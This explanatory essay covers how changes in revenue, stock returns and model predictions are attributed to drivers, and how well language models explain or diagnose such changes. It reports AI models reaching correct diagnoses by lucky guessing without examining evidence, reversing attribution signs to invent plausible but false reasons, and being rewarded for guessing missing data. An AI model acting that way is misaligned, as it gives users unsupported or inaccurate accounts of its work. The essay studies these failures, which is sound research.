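Engsted and colleagues agreed with most of this but found the claim too strong. The models give the same answer only if they use the same information. They demonstrated this with annual US data from 1871 to 2008:

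| Information in the model | Residual | Dividend news | Return news | Covariance term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns, dividend growth, dividend-price ratio | Dividend news | 47% | 35% | 18% |
| Returns, dividend growth, dividend-price ratio | Return news | 47% | 39% | 14% |
| Returns, dividend-price ratio | Dividend news | 50% | 36% | 15% |
| Dividend growth, dividend-price ratio | Return news | 38% | 28% | 34% |

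Changing the residual in the first two rows barely affects the result, and the small difference comes from the approximation in the return equation. In the last two rows, the information also changes, and the share of variance attributed to dividend news falls from 50 to 38 percent.

Engsted and colleagues also require a model to include the share price in some form, usually through the dividend-price ratio, because the equation assumes that investors know the price. Three of Chen and Zhao's stock market models left it out, and cash-flow news looked most important in those three. But Engsted and colleagues accept that the results vary a lot even among the valid models.

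The replies were right about residuals, but Chen and Zhao's practical warning still holds. Someone who reads that dividend news explains half of the market's variation needs to know which predictors the model used. Campbell and colleagues sensibly argue for choosing predictors by their forecasting power, and they note that none of the reversed results was statistically significant. Still, the 2004 finding appeared only in models that included both a price ratio with forecasting power and a measure of how cheap small value stocks were relative to small growth stocks. Part of the case for including the second predictor is that it should matter if the authors' theory of value stocks is right, which is a little circular.

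A better defense avoids the residual by measuring cash-flow news directly from companies' accounting profits, as Campbell and colleagues did over periods of two to five years. In 1929–62, the profits of value companies were clearly more sensitive to market-wide profits than those of growth companies when measured over three years or more. In 1963–2000, the difference was not statistically significant, and over five years it disappeared. The test therefore supports the finding well for the earlier period but weakly for the later one.

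### One company or the whole market

The answer also depends on whether the returns are those of individual companies or the whole market. For individual companies' returns relative to the market, Campbell and colleagues attribute 97 percent of the variance to cash-flow news and 3 percent to discount-rate news. Most news about a single company's profits is unrelated to other companies, so it averages out across the market, while changes in discount rates tend to affect many companies together.

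Even the 97 percent figure depends on how the covariance term is treated. The variance of cash-flow news is 0.1411, or 91 percent of the reported total of 0.1551. The other 6 points come from the covariance term, which the published split either leaves out of the total or assigns entirely to cash flows.

The ranking is much more reliable than the percentages. In the main model, cash-flow news has 29 times the variance of discount-rate news. When Campbell and colleagues estimated the model on data from 1963 to 2000 only, the ratio was about 7. An earlier study, *What Drives Firm-Level Stock Returns?* (1999), put it at more than 2. Cash-flow news matters more for a typical company in all three cases.

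We can't safely rank discount-rate news above or below dividend news for the market as a whole. Campbell and colleagues write that discount-rate news dominates at that level, but dividend news has the larger variance in every row of Engsted and colleagues' table.

### Writing the sentence

When a regression report shows "R² = 0.90" beside "asset allocation", a writer or language model has to answer three questions before describing the result. Did the analyst explain one fund's variation over time, or the differences among many funds? If the drivers are correlated, which order or convention divided the variation they share? Did the analyst estimate every driver, or is one of them what was left after estimating the others?

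For the pension plans, the first question matters most, and the answer doesn't need a percentage: "From 1974 to 1983, a typical plan's quarterly returns rose and fell closely with the returns on its long-term mix of assets." For the stock market, the answer has to be longer: "In monthly US data for 1927–88, news about dividends and news about future returns each had about a third of the variance of unexpected market returns, and their covariance made up the rest. The news about dividends was what remained after a model estimated the news about future returns."

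## Drivers as causes and drivers as terms in a formula

The revenue formula multiplies price and quantity as separate terms, but customers usually buy less when a price rises. Suppose the company would have sold 150 units this year if it had kept its price at 10. Its revenue would have been 1,500 instead of 1,560. The price rise therefore caused a gain of 60, but every accounting split attributes at least 200 to price.

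The accountant's 200 correctly describes price as a term in the formula. As a cause, though, price also affected quantity. Demand would have grown by 50 units at the old price, but the price rise drove away 20, and the sales records show only the net increase of 30. A manager who reads "Price added 230" might expect another price rise to add about as much. But if raising the price to 14 drove away another 20 units, revenue would fall by 20, to 1,540.

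### Replacing one mechanism at a time

To divide a change among causes, an analyst has to specify what affects what. *Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) starts from a *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In the revenue example, arrows run from price to quantity and from both price and quantity to revenue.

Every variable in the graph has a *mechanism*, the rule that sets its value given its direct causes. The mechanism for price is the company's pricing decision, and the mechanism for quantity is demand, which is how many units customers buy at each price. Revenue's mechanism is the multiplication of price by quantity. The rules can include chance, so Budhathoki and colleagues write each one as a probability distribution.

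The analyst estimates every mechanism from the old data and again from the new data, then swaps the old versions for the new ones. If T is the set of variables that already have their new mechanisms, the system as a whole follows

P^T(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ (j in T) P̃(xⱼ | causes of xⱼ) × ∏ (j not in T) P(xⱼ | causes of xⱼ)

where P is an old mechanism and P̃ a new one. A variable's contribution is the change in average revenue when it joins T. Unlike an accounting split, this follows the effects along the arrows. When the new pricing decision replaces the old one, quantity changes too, because customers respond to the new price.

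Suppose that raising the price from 10 to 12 drives away 20 units under either year's demand. The four possible combinations are then:

| | Price of 10 | Price of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's demand | 100 units, revenue 1,000 | 80 units, revenue 960 |
| This year's demand | 150 units, revenue 1,500 | 130 units, revenue 1,560 |

If demand changes first, it adds 500 to revenue and the price rise then adds 60. If price changes first, it lowers revenue by 40 and demand then adds 600. So the causal version also depends on the order, which here determines whether the price rise helped or hurt. Budhathoki and colleagues use Shapley averaging, which attributes 10 to price and 550 to demand.

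The two figures behind the average of 10 are more useful than the average itself, which is correct for neither year. Given this year's demand, the price rise earned the company 60, so it was a good decision. With last year's demand, it would have lost the company 40.

### Whether the graph settles the order

Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, argue that the causal graph can make averaging unnecessary. They work at Amazon, where managers want to know why revenue and similar figures changed. If price affects quantity, they change price first and measure quantity's own contribution at the new price:

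contribution of quantity = (n₁ − f₀(p₁)) × p₁

Here n₁ and p₁ are this year's quantity and price, and f₀ is last year's relationship between price and quantity. In the example, (130 − 80) × 12 = 600 is attributed to quantity and −40 to price. The −40 is 200 from charging more for the original 100 units, minus 240 from losing 20 units, valued at the new price.

The case for this method is strongest when only one cause has changed. Suppose demand had stayed the same and the company had raised its price to 12, so that revenue fell from 1,000 to 960. The accounting split that Zhou and colleagues started from would attribute a gain of 200 to price and a loss of 240 to volume, even though the price rise caused the whole change. In their simulations of this kind, the accounting split wrongly identified units sold as the main cause, while both their method and the averaging method came close to the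 true contributions.

The argument is weaker when price and demand both change. Zhou and colleagues object that Shapley averaging includes causally impossible orders. But an arrow from price to quantity means that price influences quantity, not that the price changed before demand did. In the supposedly impossible state, demand has grown and the company still charges 10, which it could easily have done. Their method does better in their simulations of these cases, but the simulations use the same causal order to define the true contributions. Changing price first is a clear convention, and a writer who uses it should disclose it like any other.

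### What the causal version needs

The accounting split needs four figures, all in the company's records. The causal version also needs the 80 and the 150, which nobody recorded because those situations never happened. Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution*, point out that data exist for only two states, one with all the old mechanisms and one with all the new ones. Ten mechanisms give 1,024 combinations of old and new, so the analyst has to estimate 1,022 of them.

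Quintas-Martinez and colleagues combine two ways of doing this. The first uses regression to estimate how the outcome depended on its causes in the old data, then applies that relationship to the new values of the causes. The second averages the old outcomes, giving more weight to observations that resemble the new period. The combined estimate is correct if, for each mechanism, at least one of the two is correct.

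This protects against a poor statistical model but not against a wrong account of the causes. The analyst still has to know the causal order of the variables, and no hidden factor can have changed between the periods and affected both the explanatory variables and the outcome. For example, a competitor's closure could have sent the company new customers and also encouraged it to raise its price. An analyst who didn't know about the closure could mistake its effect on sales for an effect of price.

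The old data must also cover the new conditions. If the company charged 10 throughout last year, its records contain no evidence of what customers would have bought at 12. The 80 units came from assuming that a higher price drives away 20 units whatever the level of demand. If it instead drives away the same proportion, 20 out of 150, last year's customers would have bought 86.7 units at the new price. Revenue would have been 1,040, so the price rise would have increased revenue by 40 instead of reducing it by 40. Both assumptions fit every figure in the company's records.

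The company could estimate the 150 with an experiment that keeps the price at 10 in randomly chosen regions this year, but it can no longer run one that would reveal last year's demand at 12. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) makes a related distinction between the effects of a cause, which trials measure, and the causes of an effect, which people want to know when they ask why something happened. A trial of the price rise would measure its effect on revenue, but the company would need further evidence to divide the whole 560 among its causes.

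The result also depends on which variables are in the graph. Budhathoki and colleagues applied their method to US census data from 1994 to explain why more men than women earned over $50,000. In their graph, education affects occupation, and both affect income. Almost all of the difference came from the mechanism for occupation, because men and women with the same education held different jobs. The analysis doesn't explain why their jobs differed. The graph also left out 12 of the 14 attributes in the data, so the analysis could not measure their contributions separately.

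Takada and Shingaki (2026), in *What Moved the Alarm Score?*, show that the choice of drivers matters here as well. They study alarms in industrial systems and divide each component's mechanism into its response to other components and the disturbances that reach it directly from outside. Suppose an outside disturbance to one component raises the alarm score by 10, a change in how that component responds lowers it by 7, and a second component raises it by 5. If the first component's two effects are combined into one driver, that driver gets only 3 and ranks below the second component, even though removing the disturbance would clear the alarm. Takada and Shingaki add that the causal reading can fail if a sensor measures something different after the change. The same problem arises when a company redefines "active customer".

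These demands limit how much of a business anyone can explain causally. Zhou and colleagues found that comparing one month with the next, with about 30 daily observations in each, often gave unstable results. Their working system covers more than 130 metrics and is mostly an accounting tree. In the case they describe, they added only the causal links they considered well supported, from price to units sold and from page views to the share of visits that end in a purchase. This compromise is reasonable as long as readers know which amounts are causal estimates and which are accounting terms.

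### How much of a stock move has a known reason

Commentary on share prices usually explains moves by citing news, without using a causal graph. Two older studies suggest that news often fails to explain the move. Richard Roll, in *R²* (1988), found that market-wide influences and the returns of other companies in the same industry explained about 35 percent of the variance in a typical stock's monthly returns and 20 percent in its daily returns. Leaving out the days with news about the company hardly raised these figures, though it should have raised them considerably if such news had caused most of the remaining variance.

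In *What Moves Stock Prices?* (1989), David Cutler, James Poterba and Lawrence Summers took the 50 largest one-day moves in the US market since the Second World War and looked up the reasons newspapers gave. On most of those days, the reported reason was not especially important news.

*Interpretable Systematic Risk around the Clock* (Songrun He, 2025) used the open language model Qwen to search newswire text from around the time of each sudden jump in the US market between 1997 and 2020. The model assigned each jump to one of five topics, such as macroeconomic news or geopolitical events. An investment strategy based on these topics performed well in later data, and strategies with randomly assigned topics never matched it. This is good evidence that the topics carry information about how stocks respond to different kinds of jumps. It is much weaker evidence that the assigned topic caused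 any particular jump, since a strategy can profit from topics that are right only on average.

*Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing* (Koijen and Levy, 2026) measures how much of a stock's move a language model can account for without being told the move. Koijen and Levy gave models transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives present results and take questions, asked them to predict how the share price would react, and calculated the R² of the predictions.

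The main danger in such a test is hindsight. If a model was trained on last year's internet, its training data may already include how a stock reacted. Training a model only on text from before 2015 would remove that knowledge, but a good result on data from 2015 would still come from a tool that no investor had at the time. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was not published until 2017. Koijen and Levy avoided both problems by running the models live, as companies reported. According to UChicago News' *How AI is starting to explain stock-price moves*, the test used three leading models and nearly 2,000 announcements from late 2025.

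| Basis for explaining same-day stock moves | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Earnings surprise | about 5% |
| Standard benchmarks from earlier research | 8% |
| Language models reading the full transcript | 11–16% |
| Best models after learning from past errors | about 17% |

The earnings surprise is the gap between a company's reported earnings and analysts' forecasts. The best models explained more than three times as much, and their share is higher in the working paper's abstract, at close to 20 percent.

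One method of learning from errors rewrote the model's instructions after trial and error. It cut the average squared error by about 30 percent but hardly raised R². It mostly corrected the model's tendency to expect too much from good results, and R² here comes from a regression that already adjusts for a constant bias. A second method, which built up a rulebook from past successes and mistakes, did raise R².

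The instructions the models developed are readable and often sensible. One is to treat record profits and 20 percent growth as neutral news, because investors have usually expected them. But a rule can improve predictions without identifying a cause. The timing supports the claim that something in the announcement moved the price, but attributing the move to one sentence in the transcript requires more evidence.

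An R² of 17 percent also leaves large errors. If returns on announcement days have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the best models' errors have a standard deviation of about 7.3 points, compared with 7.8 for a model that uses only the earnings surprise. The remaining variation may well have causes, including news outside the transcript and expectations that nobody recorded. Koijen and Levy expect that a perfect reading of the announcements would explain far more than earlier research has.

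So a writer who gives a confident reason for each of a fund's twenty largest price moves is almost certainly claiming too much. Some of the reasons may be well supported, and few people would doubt the cause when a share price jumps to just below a takeover offer. The 17 percent is an average over ordinary announcements, and the models had to make their predictions before they knew the result, whereas a commentator writes afterwards. If a company reports record profits and cautious guidance, the commentator can cite the guidance when the shares fall and the profits when they rise.

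A writer can safely say that the shares fell 6 percent on the day the company reported record profits and cautious guidance. Saying that they fell because of the guidance requires evidence that points to the guidance in particular, such as a fall that began when executives announced it.

### Finding a cause that somebody planted

Nobody knows all the causes of a real stock move, so researchers also test language models on problems where they planted the cause themselves. *TraceBench* (Bendinelli, Dox and Holz, 2026) simulates three simple mechanical systems: a bouncing ball, a weight sliding between two walls and a weight pushed along a slope. During each simulation, either one parameter changes, such as gravity or the ball's bounciness, or nothing does. A language model agent receives the measurements, can write and run code to analyze them, and has to name the parameter that changed, if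 any.

Some changes would be impossible to identify because they don't affect the measurements, for instance if the ball becomes bouncier after its last bounce. Bendinelli and colleagues filtered out such cases as well as they could. In the main tests, the agents also received a description of the system and three solved examples for each possible answer. Random guessing would have been right 19 percent of the time.

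| Correct answers | Low noise | High noise | Reusable program, new low-noise cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 83% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 56% | 60% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 29% | 30% | 29% |

For the last column, the agent had to write a program that named the cause, and Bendinelli and colleagues ran that program on cases the agent had not seen. The three stronger agents did worse this way than when they answered directly. Their programs seem to have captured each parameter's effects only partly.

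The most relevant result for explaining business figures is that agents were less accurate without background knowledge. Bendinelli and colleagues removed the description of the system and the names of the measurements and possible causes, leaving the agents with numbers and anonymous labels. In the high-noise test, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 83 to 51 percent and Gemini's from 56 to 31. Both scored slightly higher when the solved examples were removed instead. An agent that receives a table of revenue figures without knowing how the company sets prices or finds customers is in a similar position to the agents without descriptions.

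TraceBench gives credit for the right answer, however the agent reached it. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) also checks whether the agent looked at the evidence. The researchers plant a fault in a working data pipeline, the chain of tables and calculations that turns raw records into the figures on a company's dashboard. They then run the pipeline again and ask an agent to find the source of the resulting problem.

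In one case, the dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million, with no error message. The fault is in the exchange-rate table, which supplies the previous day's rates. The error passes through the converted payments and the revenue table to the dashboard. The researchers also planted false leads, including a report that attributes the error to the dashboard's own query. Two agents both identify the exchange-rate table as the cause. One inspected the rates and the payments and traced how they reach the dashboard, while the other read only the dashboard figure and a log.

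To tell such agents apart, Kwok and colleagues record which items each agent opened and calculate

evidence recall = items on the evidence path that the agent inspected ÷ all items on the path

They count a correct answer with a recall below one half as a lucky guess. Seven models each made 128 attempts:

| Model | Correct | Correct with enough evidence | Lucky guesses among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
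| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 59% | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 64% | 53% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63% | 52% | 17% |
| GLM-5.2 | 49% | 40% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41% | 34% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 30% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 16% | 16% |

On average, the models found the cause 48 percent of the time, and 18 percent of their correct answers were lucky guesses. GPT-5.6 Sol was right more than three times as often as Gemini 3.5 Flash, but lucky guesses made up nearly the same share of both models' correct answers. All the models were available by early July 2026, so newer ones may find more of the faults.

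All 75 lucky guesses occurred in cases where something had visibly failed, usually with an error or a failed test that could contain a clue. When a figure was wrong but nothing had visibly failed, as in the exchange-rate case, all 105 correct answers had enough evidence behind them. Describing the problem more vaguely reduced both accuracy and lucky guessing, which supports the idea that agents were picking up the answer from the wording. A manager who asks a language model how much the new campaign raised revenue may be giving it the same kind of clue.

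Evidence recall is a rough measure, because an agent can open a table without using it or find a valid route that the researchers did not list. When Kwok and colleagues checked their 64 tasks, they found 7 in which an agent that followed a single shortest route to the fault could still score below one half on evidence recall. Some of the diagnoses counted as lucky guesses may therefore have been sound.

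In one respect, both benchmarks are also easier than explaining a revenue change. Each case has at most one planted cause, so the agent never has to divide an outcome among several causes or choose an order. An agent could score 100 percent on either test and still report that price added 230 when the price rise had caused a gain of 60.

Kwok and colleagues also used evidence recall to train a smaller model, Qwen3-30B. When they rewarded it for inspecting the evidence as well as finding the fault, its accuracy rose from 29 to 37 percent, and the share of its correct answers that were lucky guesses fell from 16 to 5 percent. Training the same model to imitate example solutions lowered its accuracy to 17 percent, and about half of its correct answers were lucky guesses.

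## Whether the text matches the attribution behind it

In many firms, a program computes the attribution for a change in a number, and a language model only has to put it into words. This is easier than finding out why the number changed. The text is faithful to the attribution if it reports the drivers and their amounts correctly, even if the attribution itself is poor.

Agreement between the text and the attribution is the narrowest kind of faithfulness and the easiest to check. Suppose a table assigns 230 of a company's revenue growth to price and 330 to quantity. A text can get the *sign* wrong by saying that price reduced revenue, the *size* wrong by saying that it added 320, or the *ranking* wrong by calling price the main driver. It fails on *membership* if it credits a marketing campaign that isn't in the table, and on *coverage* if it leaves out quantity. A reader can find all of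 these mistakes by comparing the text with the table, without knowing anything about the company.

### A high risk explained by the wrong factors

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit-scoring system that uses a language model to explain its predictions. They trained the scoring model on public data about 32,581 loan applications and scored its inputs with two methods, SHAP and LIME. LIME makes many small random changes to an applicant's details and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. Pratama and Tseng averaged the two sets of scores and gave the top four inputs, with the signs of their scores, to Phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. The prompt also contained the applicant's details and asked for two or three sentences.

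They audited the text for one applicant, a 34-year-old tenant with an income of $92,000 who wanted to borrow $92,000 for a venture. The scoring model estimated a 94 percent probability of default.

| Driver | Attribution | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | Raises risk (+0.330) | Not mentioned |
| Renting a home | Raises risk | Raises risk |
| Venture loan | Lowers risk (−0.072) | Raises risk |
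| Income | Lowers risk (−0.057) | Raises risk |
| Age | Lowers risk (−0.009) | Raises risk |

The text named four factors and reversed three of them. It left out the loan amount, which was by far the largest driver and the obvious one, since the applicant wanted to borrow a full year's income. Age appeared only in the applicant's details, not among the four drivers in the prompt, so the model had no sign for age to reverse. Pratama and Tseng therefore overstate the case slightly when they write that the model reversed three of the four drivers "it was given".

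They blame the model's prior beliefs, for example that high incomes are good and ventures are speculative. Such beliefs could explain the mistake about the venture loan but not the one about income, because a belief that high incomes are good would have led to the correct sign. A simpler explanation for all three mistakes is that the prompt gave the risk as high, and the model presented everything it mentioned as a reason for that.

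Pratama and Tseng limited the number of drivers and made the model always choose its most likely next word, but these precautions were not enough to prevent the failure. Always choosing the most likely word makes the text repeatable but doesn't ensure that it is correct. They acknowledge that one text from a small model released in 2023 can't show how often such failures happen.

### How often larger models make the same mistake

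Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models explain 400 unfavorable decisions about loans, promotions, remedial classes and law school admissions. Each prompt contained the person's details and the three inputs with the largest SHAP values. Another model, Grok 4.20, then extracted the values, signs and ranks from each explanation for comparison with the prompt. The researchers checked 100 of these extractions by hand and found 94 entirely correct.

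| Percent correct | Values | Signs | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |

With three signs per text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made about 17 sign errors in 400 texts, while GPT-4o mini made more than 300. Phi-2's failure therefore looks typical of small models. The comparison includes no model from the second half of 2026, and newer models may well do better.

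The errors also follow the pattern of the Phi-2 case. In 86 percent of them, the text presented an input that favored the person as a reason for the unfavorable decision. The two small models made this error on more than half of the favorable inputs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 made it on 3 percent.

Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods". In their German loan data, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favor, although it sounds like a weakness. GPT-4o mini never described this or two similar cases correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80 to 94 percent of the time. A loan officer would probably miss the mistake, because most people would expect the false version.

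Some prompts made an invented reason likely. In a third of the student cases, all three inputs pointed toward passing, but the students still got remedial classes because the researchers had set the threshold at a 10 percent predicted risk of failing. A faithful explanation would have been that the main factors were in the student's favor and the threshold was low. Two Mistral models instead described strengths as weaknesses, for instance by telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past".

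The errors affected women more than men. In the promotion data, one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favor, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had experience in that range, so the model got the sign of the most important input right for only 37 percent of women, compared with 70 percent of men. Hiding employees' sex from the model would not have solved the problem, because the cause was their experience.

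High accuracy can also hide vagueness. Van den Bulck and colleagues calculate it as

accuracy = correct statements ÷ statements that can be checked

A text that mentions "a long loan" instead of "a 48-month loan" gives no value to check, so it can't lose points for getting the value wrong. The accuracy figures therefore need a coverage figure beside them. In this study, even the weakest model mentioned 94 percent of the three main inputs, so omissions do not explain the high scores.

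### When the scores themselves disagree

A text can match its attribution perfectly and still give a ranking that another method would reject. In Pratama and Tseng's system, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs, averaged over many applicants, but ordered them differently. Pratama and Tseng measured the agreement with *Kendall's τ*, which compares every pair of items in two rankings:

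τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Here τ was 0.43 for eight inputs, so 20 of the 28 pairs were in the same order and 8 were not. LIME's top input, owning a home, ranked only eleventh under SHAP.

The evidence for disagreement is limited. Eight inputs are too few to distinguish moderate agreement from chance (p = 0.18), and the SHAP scores covered 100 applicants while the LIME scores covered 50. But the practical problem remains, because the system averaged the two sets of scores and passed on only the top four drivers. As Pratama and Tseng point out, averaging two conflicting rankings doesn't produce a consensus. In such a text, "the most important factor" has no definite meaning unless the writer names the scoring method.

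Their other evidence of instability could come from a perfectly stable model. Income's SHAP value had the same sign for only 53 percent of applicants, which they compare to a coin flip and connect to the failed text. But even if every extra dollar of income lowered the risk by the same amount, income would get a negative SHAP value for applicants with above-average incomes and a positive one for the rest, because the baseline is the average prediction. The sign would be reliable for each applicant even though it varied between them.

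A better test would recompute one applicant's scores with a different comparison sample and see whether the sign changed. It would also help to know where the signs in the prompt came from, because Pratama and Tseng write that their averaging discards the sign but don't explain how they restored it.

Two more problems arise before the language model writes anything. First, it received only the top four drivers, which on average made up 72 percent of an applicant's total attribution in absolute value, so more than a quarter was missing from its input. Second, the scoring model relied heavily on the lender's own loan grade, which already reflects past defaults, while past default itself ranked sixteenth of seventeen inputs. A text that followed the attribution scores would leave out past default, even for an applicant whose past default had led to the bad grade.

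### Copying a ranking and inferring one

Some systems give a language model the applicant's details and the prediction and ask for the reasons, without computing an attribution first. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach and the attribution-first one on consumer loans with 24 inputs. Their scoring models were a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The language models were GPT-4 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

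When the prompt contained the ranking, the language models reproduced it with only one error in 3,000 outputs, writing the name "Past 2 Months" instead of "Past 2 Years". But their instructions were to copy the order exactly, and the output was a list without signs, amounts or sentences. Claude Sonnet 4.6's 92 percent accuracy on ranks in the study of 400 decisions is a better guide to how accurate a model is when it writes prose and also sees the person's details.

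Without the ranking, the models had to infer which four inputs mattered most:

| Share of the true top four named | No examples | Two solved examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Logistic regression** | | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 18% |
| **XGBoost** | | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 20% |

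Picking four of the 24 inputs at random would score about 17 percent on average, so three of the six results without examples are worse than chance. The language models probably chose inputs that usually matter in lending rather than the ones that mattered most in the scoring model. Providing two examples helped more with the logistic regression than with XGBoost, perhaps because the logistic regression uses the same weights for every applicant, while an input's effect in XGBoost can depend on the other inputs.

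The order was no better when Geng and colleagues asked for a full ranking of all 24 inputs, with Kendall's τ never exceeding 0.40. This doesn't prove the inferred rankings were useless, because SHAP and LIME only reached 0.43 with each other in Pratama and Tseng's system. But SHAP and LIME both compute their scores from the scoring model's predictions for many altered inputs. A language model that sees one applicant and one prediction has very little information about how the scoring model works.

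### Computing the figures before the model writes

If a text has to describe how attributions change over time, a writer who is given the attributions must still work out the changes. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions*, measured how much of this work a language model can do reliably. Their XGBoost model predicts next month's stock returns from 30 characteristics, such as momentum and trading volume. They calculated each characteristic's share of the model's total SHAP importance for each month, and the language model had to describe how these shares had changed over six months.

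The researchers first gave it only the raw monthly shares. Next, a program added the six-month change, the slope of a fitted line and a label for the trend's direction. Finally, the program also listed which characteristics had overtaken others, meaning that they had a smaller share in the first month and a larger one in the last.

The model also had to list its factual claims in a fixed format, each with a reference to the supporting evidence. A program counted a claim as faithful if the model was allowed to use that evidence and the claim's subject, relation and value matched it. These are the results for Qwen3-32B, an open model:

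| Correct claims | All | Trends | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw monthly shares | 69.6% | 34.0% | 52.5% |
| Computed changes and trends added | 90.3% | 99.0% | 57.3% |
| Overtaking added | 99.6% | 93.1% | 100.0% |

With only the current month's figures, the model scored 91.0 percent overall. Adding five months of raw data lowered its score by about 21 points, because it then calculated trends and often got them wrong. Each kind of claim became accurate once a program calculated the answer.

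Trend accuracy later fell from 99.0 to 93.1 percent, but this may only reflect labeling. In a separate sample, Kim and colleagues found that every text marked wrong on the trend had instead reported a change, which their program counted as a different type of claim.

The model reached 100 percent for overtaking because the answer was in the prompt and it no longer had to compare the sequences. The result does not mean that it became better at comparing them. This is good news for a finance department, because a spreadsheet can do the comparison more cheaply and without mistakes.

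Two smaller Qwen3 models tuned to follow instructions also benefited, rising from 83 to 97 percent and from 72 to nearly 100. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66 to 54 percent, but the program could parse fewer than half of its outputs, so that comparison is unreliable.

Even when the figures are computed, what counts as an increase must be defined. Suppose momentum's share is 10.0, 7.0, 7.5, 8.0, 9.0 and 9.8 percent in six successive months. The share falls by 0.2 percentage points from the first month to the last, but the fitted line slopes upward. Kim and colleagues' program would correctly report both a negative change and an "increasing" trend. A text that says only that momentum "became more important" would match the trend but contradict the change.

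The 99.6 percent covers the structured list of claims, not the prose that a reader sees. Kim and colleagues partly filled this gap by giving Claude Opus 5 400 of the texts without the evidence and asking which way one characteristic had moved. It answered correctly for 399, which is reassuring about the main trend, but the test didn't check every sentence. Claude also rated the texts about 2 out of 5 for combining the evidence into an interpretation, so they were accurate but read more like lists.

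The score also doesn't measure whether the SHAP values are correct or whether the stock model predicts returns well. The correlation between the model's ranking of stocks by predicted return and their actual ranking averaged only 0.036, so "Momentum became more important" describes a weak forecasting model rather than the market.

### Checking the text afterwards

Since the attribution is available, a program can also check the finished text against it and return the text for correction. *How good is my story?* (2024) tested an early version of this check by shuffling SHAP values among the inputs before a language model wrote about them. Every text then contained an error in sign or rank relative to the original table, and the check caught all of them.

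He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, used the check in a revision loop. One language model extracts the ranks, signs and values from a text, a simple program compares them with the SHAP table, and the writing model revises the text. They started with 100 texts by an older DeepSeek model, choosing the worst of four batches to leave room for improvement. The check found errors in 30 of these texts at first, and in 3 after two revisions by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

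The feedback in this version named only the input and the type of error, such as a wrong rank, without giving the right answer. Adding another model that spelled out the correction left 9 faulty texts instead of 3. A further model that suggested how to improve the text's flow made the ranks less accurate on four of the five datasets, since moving sentences can change which input appears most important.

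The same kind of extraction guided the revisions and produced the final count, so the 3 is the number of texts that still failed the check. Some of those texts may have been correct, because He and Martens found that the extracting model sometimes misread a faithful text. Using five extracting models and taking a vote reduced the problem for four of the five writers they tested. Their scoring also counts a missing value as correct, so a writer could pass by replacing a number with "many" or "some".

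Pratama and Tseng recommend checking direction, membership and coverage, and using a fixed template whenever a text fails. These checks would have stopped the text about the 34-year-old applicant, but they would have missed its claim that the case was "similar to other high-risk cases". The prompt included an instruction to compare the case with typical patterns but contained no other cases. Checks on drivers alone don't cover such comparisons, so it's safer not to ask for them.

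### Drivers that are not in the data

Computing the attribution first requires that the figures exist. *FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) gave language model agents 100 tasks in which they had to explain a company's change in revenue between two quarters. The agents had to report the change, name up to five drivers with their directions and dollar amounts, and explain changes in profit margins.

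For Apple in mid-2017, the reference answer is a fall of $7.5 billion, including $2.7 billion in Greater China and $2.1 billion in Europe. The score averages several parts: whether the agent named the right drivers, whether it gave their correct directions and amounts, and how well it reported the margins and the total change.

Agents scored an average of 0.256 out of 1 with only the basic tools, 0.322 when they also received procedures and scripts written by people, and 0.249 when they wrote their own procedures. These averages cover eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and leave out a ninth that failed every task. The supplied procedures helped far more with choosing an optimal portfolio, raising the score from 0.247 to 0.719, because the scripts could calculate the answer for that task.

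No script could do that for many of the revenue drivers, because the agents' data tool contained only company totals and the reference answers came from sales by region and product. Agents had instructions to use only the data provided and to enter "null" for anything they could not determine. An agent that followed them would lose points for the missing drivers, while one that guessed "Greater China" from general knowledge of Apple could gain some. Bek and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the scores of agents that avoid unsupported guesses. They do not report how often agents left the drivers blank or made them up, so the low average could reflect blank answers, invented ones or both.

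The scoring also accepts only one way of dividing the change. All five drivers in the Apple answer are regions, so an agent that correctly divided the same $7.5 billion by product would match none of them.

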